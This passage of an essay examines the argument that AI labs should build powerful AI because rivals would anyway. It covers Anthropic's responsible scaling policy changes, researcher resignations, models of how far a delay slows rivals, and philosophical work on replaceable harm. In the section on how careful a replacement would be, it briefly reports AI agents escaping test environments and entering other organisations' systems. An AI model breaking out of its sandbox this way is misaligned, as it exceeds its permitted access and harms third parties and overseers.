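Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's "top" is far from safe enough. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that a company can still pull others upward, though less strongly, when it is not in front. If so, the argument gives Anthropic a reason to exist and to be good, but a weaker reason to lead.

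### When Anthropic would stop

In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The promise fits the better-hands version of the argument. If nobody could build powerful AI safely, careful developers would have little advantage over careless ones, and step 2 would fail. Someone who relied only on the no-difference version could keep building even then, since rivals would be building the same thing.

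But the condition would be hard to meet. One report from Chadwick was enough to end Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb, because it depended on a fact about Germany. Amodei's reason depends on a belief about what is possible, which he could still hold after many failed attempts. In 2023 Anthropic had put the burden of proof the other way round. It said that, until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, it should always act as though it might be in a "pessimistic" scenario, in which safety is an unsolvable problem, or a "near-pessimistic" one, in which it might help to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

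### The removed pause commitment

The first Responsible Scaling Policy contained a more definite condition. If Anthropic's models reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause training, whatever its rivals did. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

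Anthropic's commitment always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in 2024, widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

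Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason, since catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reports, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

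Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company might be unable to put the most demanding safeguards in place on its own. The research institute RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect a model from theft by the most capable states.

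The new policy also changes the standard Anthropic sets for itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic undertook to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. Under the new one, it says that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. By that standard, a company may release a model it considers dangerous if it believes that holding back would leave AI development to less responsible companies. In effect, Anthropic has applied the moral premise to itself and predicted that a pause would do harm.

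Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

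These promises leave out the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. If every company adopted the same terms, no company in such a race would have to stop, and each could truthfully cite the others as its reason. The terms could also help if companies could show one another that they were being careful.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version and then warmed to it. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and that it might have pushed others to act. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also like that the new version removes an incentive to deny that a model has reached a threshold. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

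Anthropic did hold back alone later that year. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reported the decision on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay shows that Anthropic can still choose to wait, although its policy no longer requires it to.

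### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned publicly in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI staff had not taken in how much was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

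In criticizing Anthropic, Coxon argues that the better-hands version of the argument does not restrain the people who accept it. The more dangerous they think AI is, the more they want to stop someone careless from building it first, and the faster they work. If two companies each thought the other was more careless, both would speed up, and at least one would be wrong about being the more careful developer.

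Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Commercial pressure would give a company a motive to build even if all its competitors were responsible.

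### Shaya Zarkesh on distrust

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because the company existed. That view directly contradicts step 4. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026, updated 1 December), Zarkesh does not doubt his former colleagues' motives, and he praises their safety research and recent sacrifices, including the training delay.

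He worries that good motives can make compromises on safety easier to justify, because if Anthropic is likelier than its rivals to do good, altruists have a strong reason to keep it ahead. He thinks its strategy drifted in this way. At first the company was unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it saw pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. He believes it has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by producing models whose outputs Chinese developers can use to train their own, which is called distillation.

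The most original part of the letter concerns beliefs about rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. Zarkesh infers that the company has an institutional incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because the more charitably it sees them, the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds. Individuals have a similar incentive, because someone who has built a life around doing good will find it painful to conclude that a rival is decent if that casts doubt on years of work. Zarkesh says he recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left.

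The no-difference version creates less of this incentive, because a chemist who relies on it can think well of the other applicant.

Anthropic's distrust of its rivals may be justified even though it has an incentive to distrust them. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic might hold a low opinion of its competitors even if it had nothing to gain from doing so. Zarkesh also relies mostly on his own experience and conversations. His argument supports giving Anthropic's judgement of its rivals less weight than an outsider's, and the same goes for OpenAI's judgement of Anthropic.

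The discount affects Anthropic's remaining promises. Under the 2026 policy, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, it must match their precautions and delay until it has done so. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong, much as Groves judged the evidence about a German bomb.

Zarkesh also thinks that distrust undermines step 3. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports his remark that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence. His example is OpenAI's decision in November to publish figures on how well its base models predict text. Companies normally guard such figures closely, although the figures could help them agree on a pace. He saw the decision as a sincere conciliatory gesture and was dismayed that Amodei gave it only one sentence. He concedes that OpenAI may favour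 a measure that suits its own competitive position.

He does not ask Anthropic to close. He thinks that it could still do a great deal of good, that it no longer needs to justify its existence with a low opinion of everyone else, and that Amodei and Altman should talk to each other more.

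## Would someone else build it as soon and as dangerously?

Amodei predicts that if one company declines to build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast. Compton made a similar prediction about German physicists in 1942, and he was wrong. Both predictions are about what other people would do, so evidence can support or undermine them before anyone considers the ethics.

The factual premise combines four questions:

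1. Does a replacement come at all?
2. How soon?
3. How careful is the replacement?
4. Does my taking part change what the others do?

The last question is easy to overlook because the phrase "someone else will" suggests that the others will carry out settled plans whatever I do.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. A careful firm is deciding whether to build a dangerous technology. If it takes part, total risk is 10 per cent. If it abstains and a less careful firm replaces it, total risk is 12 per cent. If it abstains and nobody replaces it, total risk is 4 per cent, which comes from firms already in the field. Let q be the probability that a replacement comes. If the firm abstains, total risk in per cent is:

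12q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 8q

If the firm stays out, total risk is 4 + 8q per cent, where q is the probability that another firm would replace it. If it takes part, total risk is 10 per cent, so taking part lowers risk only if q exceeds 0.75. The threshold is this high because taking part lowers risk by two percentage points if a replacement would have come, but raises it by six if none would have. A firm that is 70 per cent sure of being replaced would raise total risk by joining, from 9.6 to 10 per cent, even though its replacement would be more dangerous.

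If joining also speeds up the race and raises total risk with the firm to 11 per cent, the threshold for q rises to 0.875. At 12 per cent, taking part would not lower risk even if the firm were certain to be replaced.

The threshold also depends heavily on how careful the replacement is. If a reckless replacement would bring total risk to 20 per cent, the original firm, at 10 per cent, lowers the risk by building if q is above 0.375. If the replacement is nearly as careful and would bring total risk to 10.5 per cent, q must be above about 0.92. Timing can matter even more. Suppose the replacement would take two years longer, and researchers would use that time to find better safeguards, bringing total risk with the replacement down to 9 per cent. Abstaining is then safer even if the replacement is certain to come.

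The no-difference version of the argument has the strictest requirement. If the firm and its replacement each pose a 10 per cent risk, taking part makes no difference to the overall risk only when q is exactly 1.

### How far behind the others are

How long a refusal delays AI progress depends on which company refuses. If the leading company stops, the runner-up's AI becomes the best in the world, so the delay is the time the runner-up needs to catch up to where the leader was. A refusal by the company in third place causes no delay. By Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American companies, the leader's departure would delay progress by a few months at first. In a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Stephen Downes relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

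Better data exist for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. For each open model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of capability tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases mostly had similar lags at launch, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

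Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, measured an average lag of four months on its own index for the first months of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the lag for cybersecurity alone. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public test questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released, which would make all these estimates too short.

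On these figures, a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse gains roughly three to ten months before anyone can download something comparable. That is long enough to fix some of the software flaws an attacker would exploit, but not long enough to adopt and enforce a treaty.

However, all these lags are for followers that have a leader to learn from. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal and worse algorithms to steal. A company four months behind today might therefore need much more than four months to reach the same point by itself. It is hard to say how much more, since Chinese companies have always had American models to learn from.

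Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds a reason to expect a slower replacement. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If so, a Chinese company that took over the lead would need nearly two years for work that the American company could have done in one.

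But Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as other states can distil or steal American models. A theft could close the whole gap overnight. "They will have it anyway" would then be true, but only because the leader had built the technology in the first place.

### What a delay by one company changes

Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that this would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

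*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's model, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. In the model, AI speeds up AI research, so anything that slows the research now also delays later systems' help with it.

Anthropic's delay slows that research very little. The company postponed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its researchers kept working. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the effects of this kind of limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which assesses a proposal from OpenAI. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, and when pretraining resumes, the company applies them all at once and quickly returns to near its old trend. Meanwhile, it can keep improving its existing models through post-training, the stages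 that follow pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could now produce an AI able to take over AI research.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. This would happen if, for example, the postponed AI would have helped Anthropic's researchers more than the calculation assumes. An estimate of the training delay alone also omits other things the company did at the same time. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer.

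Waiting periods have larger effects. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During the wait, researchers use the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model and found that research slows but does not stop, because the previous model is only slightly weaker. But the delays add up, since the wait applies to each new model.

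A stricter measure would limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate the effect of a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027.

| Measure | What arrives later | Forecast delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
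| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
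| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The two sets of figures for waiting periods agree well, but they come from the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland says his figures for the 60–90-day wait are highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. He also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and a finding that milder steps achieve little helps his case. But the group has put its model online, where others can test different assumptions.

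The figure of two to three days mostly reflects how little Anthropic gave up, so it is not evidence that rivals would fill Anthropic's place. If the company had also stopped its research, the effect would have depended much more on what the other companies did, which the figure for the training delay does not measure.

A short delay does not automatically make the factual premise true either, since its value depends on what people can do with the time. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Of the measures in the table, only the cap on computing power gains that much time. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. If he is right, the few months that one company could gain by leaving would be worth little unless they helped bring about a wider agreement.

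### How careful the replacement would be

There is no common measure of how careful AI companies are, and the people who know most about a company usually work for it or for a competitor. The public record of accidents helps somewhat. Parrack lists incidents over the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems, including a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

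This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's most likely replacement would be less careful. OpenAI also paused training and cancelled a release, so it sometimes holds back. And a company that examines its agents' behaviour closely will have more incidents to report than one that doesn't.

The same incidents are relevant to speed. Parrack says that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. If carelessness causes such delays, a more dangerous replacement may well take longer to build the same technology.

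Lifland does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. If nobody knows how, a careful company and a careless one may run much the same risk when they build it. In the worked example, the required probability of replacement rose from 0.75 to about 0.92 when the gap in risk between the firm and its replacement shrank from two percentage points to half a point.

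A company can monitor a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it can do neither once people have downloaded an open-weight model, however careful it was during training. For dangers that come from misuse, such as cyberattacks, the "someone else" whose conduct matters may therefore be whoever downloads the model.

### Replacing an employee

One employee who refuses a job seldom stops the project, but the employer may still lose part of that person's work. People who make the replacement argument have often ignored this loss.

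MacAskill imagines Sophie, the graduate from his charity example, taking an engineering job at a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her salary. Such jobs are competitive, so someone else would take the post if she did not. She therefore makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would with her replacement, which he thinks unlikely. In a footnote he grants that replacement can be considerably more complicated in practice. He sets this aside because it does not affect his philosophical point, though it does matter to someone deciding whether to take an actual job.

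A refusal can also affect other jobs, because the replacement has to come from somewhere. Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) contrasts a "Simple Analysis", which compares a worker only with the next candidate, with an analysis of the whole chain of replacements. If the chemist turns down the nerve-agent post, the applicant who gets it leaves another job, which a third person may fill, and so on until a job stays empty or someone enters from outside the field. The effect of the refusal is the sum of all these changes. If the applicant came from another weapons laboratory, that laboratory is now short of a chemist, but if the applicant came from a hospital, some of the harm falls on its patients.

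When one researcher refuses to work on the technology, pay rises very slightly, which draws other people into the field but also leads companies to employ fewer researchers. If a 1 per cent rise in pay draws in 1 per cent more people and leads companies to employ 1 per cent fewer, each refusal brings in half a replacement on average, so the workforce shrinks by half a person. Where the skills take years to learn, few newcomers arrive and the loss is closer to a whole person.

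80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, later withdrew much of what it had said about replaceability. In its early years it had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologises for that. It points out that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that organisations often describe their best candidate as much better than the next. It adds that taking a very harmful job still adds a lot of harm even if half of the job's effect would have happened anyway.

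80,000 Hours also worried about the opposite mistake, that it had put people off useful jobs, including some at 80,000 Hours itself, by leading them to think others would do the work just as well.

The argument that someone else would do a harmful job anyway is weaker for a highly skilled applicant. The better a chemist is, the less a replacement would have achieved by comparison, and the more nerve agent the laboratory makes because it hired that chemist. Skill counts in the applicant's favour only where it makes the work safer, as it might for someone hired to test safeguards.

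Relying mainly on general reasoning and on what employers told it, 80,000 Hours concluded that the size of the effect is highly uncertain and varies from job to job. It advised applicants to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Applicants can often get a useful answer, whereas a company can't expect one from a competitor it asks about its plans.

### When the premise makes itself true

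Suppose two companies would each stop if they expected the other to stop. Each expects the other to continue, so both continue. Both forecasts come true, and each company can cite the other's behaviour as proof that its own refusal would have been pointless. But if each had expected the other to stop, both would have stopped, and those forecasts would have come true as well.

The case is different if one company would build the technology regardless of what its rivals did, perhaps because it expects large profits or sees little danger. A second company is then right that the first will continue, and the first would do so even if the second came to expect otherwise.

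New entrants can also make it more likely that someone else would build the technology. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company has three rivals and that each would carry on with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which is the higher threshold in the worked example. A fourth such rival raises it to about 0.94. So a company that enters the field because somebody else would have built the technology becomes another rival that the next company can cite for the same reason.

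Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. One visible refusal might make the others more willing to stop, or it might encourage them to speed up and take the lead that company gave up. The self-fulfilling account predicts that they would become more willing to stop, at least where they are building mainly out of fear of each other.

There is some evidence that this fear matters. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that within a day of Amodei's September call for a slower pace, Altman, Musk and the head of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with it. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace. These people may have meant that they would slow down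 if the others did. But a company gives up almost nothing by agreeing in public. Parekh also notes that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and that neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal. The premise could therefore be largely self-fulfilling among American companies and still be true of China for other reasons.

Companies' reactions to a rival slowing down are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's pauses are both chances to observe those reactions. If other companies postponed their own training or offered to match the delay, that would suggest they had been racing because their rivals were. If they carried on as planned, Anthropic's forecast would look sound, though six weeks may be too short for a competitor to change its schedule. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026)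 proposes a pause that ends if no one follows, which would test rivals' reactions deliberately.

Outsiders can't yet observe most of this, because companies rarely publish when a training run starts or how much computing power it uses. Larsen and Dean propose that each company regularly disclose how it divides its computing power between research and serving customers, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Repeated disclosures would show whether one company's research shrinks or grows after another cuts back. A company that wants to slow down could then rely on these figures rather than on its own opinion of its rivals.

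## If taking part makes no difference, can it still be wrong?

Los Alamos finished the bomb without Rotblat, and a weapons laboratory with many applicants can replace almost any chemist who turns it down. When the factual premise is true, the defence depends on the moral premise, that an act is not wrong because of an outcome it does not make worse. Philosophers have been trying to refute that premise for half a century, and some of those who tried hardest came to accept most of it.

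### What Glover concedes

Glover first separates the chemist from people who each do a little harm. An election has what he calls an absolute threshold. A candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that does not tip the balance changes nothing. A power shortage has only a discrimination threshold, because each heater lengthens the power cut, but by too little for anyone to notice. Glover's principle of divisibility holds each bandit who steals beans responsible for a fraction of the villagers' hunger, but it applies only to gradual harms like the power cut.

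A company that adds its own risk to everyone else's is in the bandits' position, but the replaceable chemist is not. Glover also adds a qualification. If only one person in the country runs a heater despite an appeal to save electricity, the extra use never adds up to anything noticeable, and Glover is inclined to say that this person does no harm at all. The same heater would do some harm if many others were on. He sees no paradox in this because he thinks the value of an act can depend on how other people behave, and the chemist's defence relies on the same idea.

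Glover's main reply to the chemist is to count more consequences. He considers the better research a refuser might do, the example the refuser might set, and the job's effects on the person who takes it. A chemist who joins in order to work slowly has to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine a habit of deceit to one part of life. Feelings also lag behind beliefs. An atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday, and a chemist with excellent utilitarian reasons for making nerve agents may still feel disgusted with himself. This matters to Glover because he thinks people need some self-respect to behave morally at all. These effects count most against the better-hands version, which depends on the participant staying careful for years.

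Glover thinks people often underrate spirals, in which one act makes further acts of the same kind more likely. In a run on a currency, every sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. Refusals might spread similarly among scientists. Nobody would notice the difference between 8,341,692 votes for a party and 8,341,691, but Glover applies divisibility again and credits each vote with a fraction of the spiral it contributes to. However, people can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, so a scientist has little idea whether his refusal would contribute to one.

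When the side effects are too weak, or favour taking the job, Glover concludes that we should accept the argument. He rejects two ways of avoiding this conclusion. One is a list of absolute prohibitions, but it would have to run from "never work on chemical weapons" to "never fail to vote", and nobody has explained how to decide which acts belong on it. The other is what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line in the novelist's Nobel lecture about letting the lie come into the world, but not through oneself. Glover objects that someone who follows this principle when refusing does more harm keeps his own hands clean at other people's expense. He also thinks the principle relies on a doubtful belief that doing harm is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm.

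### Parfit's two killings

Derek Parfit tried to show that the moral premise is false. "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), begins with the same idea of harm that the chemist uses, that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit knows that this departs from ordinary speech, and he defends it with an example about helping. If a rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and knows that somebody else will save the life but nobody else can save the arm, the rescuer should save the arm.

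Parfit then describes two killings. In Case One, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. In Case Two, X tricks the man into drinking a poison that causes a painful death within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In both cases, neither killer makes the man worse off, given what the other does. Y's act in Case Two shortens the man's life by a few minutes, but Parfit thinks the painless death outweighs that. If an act's own effects were the only effects that could make it wrong, neither X nor Y would have done wrong, and Parfit calls that conclusion absurd.

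Parfit keeps the definition of harm but changes the account of wrongness. He argues that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong "because it is one of a set of acts that together harm ...". He then has to limit the set. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire had no part in killing him. So Parfit adds that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. In both killings, that group is X and Y.

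Case Three shows how this condition can clear someone of blame. X gives the man the poison as before. Y can save another person's life only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly, and Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Y would not have acted if X had not used the poison, so the smallest group is X alone. Parfit concludes that X is the real murderer, although Y killed the man, and that Y did what he ought to have done.

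### Laboratories that race and laboratories that wait

If three laboratories are racing to build a system that would cause a catastrophe if any of them finished it, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would not prevent the catastrophe. But all three could prevent it by stopping together, and no smaller group could, so on Parfit's principle each of them acts wrongly by continuing.

The verdict is less clear if the danger comes from the race itself and it takes at least two laboratories to cause the catastrophe. Any two of the three could then have prevented it, so there are three smallest groups instead of one. Parfit faces the same difficulty in his example of five people who stand on a platform to raise a lift when four would have been enough, and he admits that his condition needs a further clause.

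It also matters why each laboratory is racing. Suppose there are only two, A and B, and B builds only because A does. If A had stopped, B would have stopped too, so A alone is the smallest group and B is in the position of Y in Case Three. This verdict favours a company that says it is building only because its rivals are. But if A also builds only because B does, and each would notice in time if the other stopped, either could have ended the race on its own. Each then makes a difference by continuing, so the defence fails at step 2, regardless of the moral premise.

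Now suppose that laboratory A builds the system. Laboratory B has done nothing, but it has the staff and the money and would have built the system if A had not. This is the chemist's situation. A alone is not the smallest group, because B would have taken over if A had declined. A and B together are not that group either, if we take Parfit's words literally, because B held back, and acting differently would have meant building the system. No group meets the condition, so the principle gives no reason to think that A acted wrongly.

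One could extend the principle by treating readiness as an act. B hired people and bought equipment, and if it had not done so and A had not built, there would have been no catastrophe. The extended principle implies that A acts wrongly, but also that B does, even though B has hurt nobody. It still doesn't apply to the other applicant for the chemist's post, who may have done nothing to prepare and would have said yes if asked.

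Parfit does not discuss a backup killer who never acts. In his closest example, the rescuer can save either a life or an arm, and someone else would save the life if the rescuer did not. Parfit says that saving the life would then be no benefit. By the same reasoning, a harm that someone else would certainly have done is no harm. Parfit's moral mathematics therefore supports the moral premise in the case of the replaceable chemist.

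Other principles about groups may apply more widely. Jedenheim Edling states a "Simple Principle" that if a group has a reason not to do something together, each member has a reason not to do their part. Any combination of what the members do counts as a group action, including "A builds and B waits". A and B have a reason not to do that together, since they could both have renounced the system, so A has a reason not to build. But B's part is to wait, so the principle also implies that B has a reason not to wait. This is odd, because B's most likely alternative is to build.

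### Harm when a second cause is waiting

The problem starts with the definition of harm. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, a killer does not harm her victim when someone else would have killed him anyway. By this definition, the assassin who shot the dictator did not harm him, because her colleague would have shot him if she hadn't.

Matthew Hanser avoids this result by dropping the comparison. *On Harming and Killing* (McMahan, 2005) explains that, for Hanser, the harm of death is the loss of a person's vital powers, such as sight, and its size doesn't depend on what would otherwise have happened. People who die now suffer the same harm even if something else would have destroyed most of their powers within a minute. The alternative affects only how great a misfortune the death is. On this view, the dictator suffers the full harm of death,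 and so do the people whom the chemist's weapons kill.

McMahan defends the comparison with a medical case. A surgeon can save a patient's life by removing a brain tumour, but the patient will be left blind. McMahan agrees that losing one's sight is a harm whatever the alternative, but if the patient consents, the surgeon should operate, because the patient would otherwise die. To judge a harmful act, we often have to ask what would have happened without it, so McMahan concludes that Hanser's account will run into the problem of the waiting second cause after all. He does not claim that comparative accounts have solved it.

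McMahan's example shows that a comparison with what would otherwise have happened can justify a harm, but it helps the chemist less than it seems to. The operation leaves the surgeon's patient better off, whereas the people the nerve agent kills gain nothing from this chemist making it instead of another. A critic can therefore accept everything McMahan says about the surgeon and still insist that a harm needs a justification, and that it isn't enough that the victims would have suffered it anyway.

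In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Petersson (2004) uses Parfit's definition to challenge Parfit's own solution. Whether X and Y together made the man in Case One worse off depends on what would have happened without the pair of shots. Parfit assumes that neither would have fired. But the smallest change to the facts that removes the pair is for only one of them to fire, and then the man still dies. So by the test Parfit applies to single acts, the pair may be as harmless as each shot in it.

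Petersson suggests that each shot is wrong because of its role as a cause, which it can have without making a difference. In Case Two, Y alone causes the death, though the man would have died that evening regardless. In Case One, each shot sets off a process that is enough to kill. Petersson argues that a consequentialist could count this tendency to cause a harmful event against an act, even if the event would have happened anyway. The shots then belong to the set because of what each one does, and they are not wrong merely because they belong to it.

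Unlike Parfit's principle, this idea applies to the laboratory that builds while another waits, because A has started something that leads to catastrophe and B has not. Petersson claims only that people who agree with Parfit about the two shooters are committed to something like this idea, not that it is correct. A consequentialist could still ask why the tendency should matter when the same number of people die with or without it.

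Causation can also be a poor guide to guilt. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft, discusses a man who is about to cross a desert. One person poisons his water bottle, another then punctures it, and the man dies of thirst. The second person certainly caused him to die of thirst. But a doctor who saves a patient also causes the patient to die at a different time and in a different way, and nobody calls that killing. Parfit adds that if the second person punctured the bottle to save the man from the poison, we would say that he was trying to save a life.

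### Jackson's objections and Parfit's change of mind

Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists should keep judging each act by its own effects. Petersson sets out three objections to Parfit from Jackson's essay *Which effects* (1997). The most important is about who does the killing. In Case One, Y kills the man alone if X holds fire, and X and Y kill him together if X fires. So anyone who says that X must hold fire is giving weight to who causes the death, which conflicts with judging acts by how good or bad the world is afterwards.

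Ben Eggleston answered that the killer's identity can affect how we judge conduct even if it does not affect how we rank outcomes. In his example, I can either kill one of your parents or let you kill both, and a consequentialist would say that I act better if I kill the one. Petersson is not persuaded, because my conduct is better only because one person dies instead of two. He seems right, and the objection still applies to anyone who condemns X on purely consequentialist grounds without identifying a further effect of X's act.

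Jackson also compared Case Two with Case Three. He said that Y's act benefits somebody in both, by sparing the victim pain in Case Two and by saving another person in Case Three, so a consequentialist cannot condemn one act and approve the other. Petersson replies that nobody gains overall in Case Two, since the painless death only makes up for the minutes of life the victim loses. Petersson adds that Y's act depends on X's in Case Three but not in Case Two.

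Jackson's remaining complaint was that Parfit makes guilt depend on physical details, such as which bullet reached the heart first. Petersson points out that Parfit's principle ignores those details when both people shoot. But the complaint still applies when laboratory B is waiting to build what laboratory A is building. Under the principle, A belongs to a group that together does the harm if B has independently started before A finishes and would have finished too, but not if B hasn't started and only would have. It is hard to believe that A's guilt depends on whether B has already ordered its first equipment.

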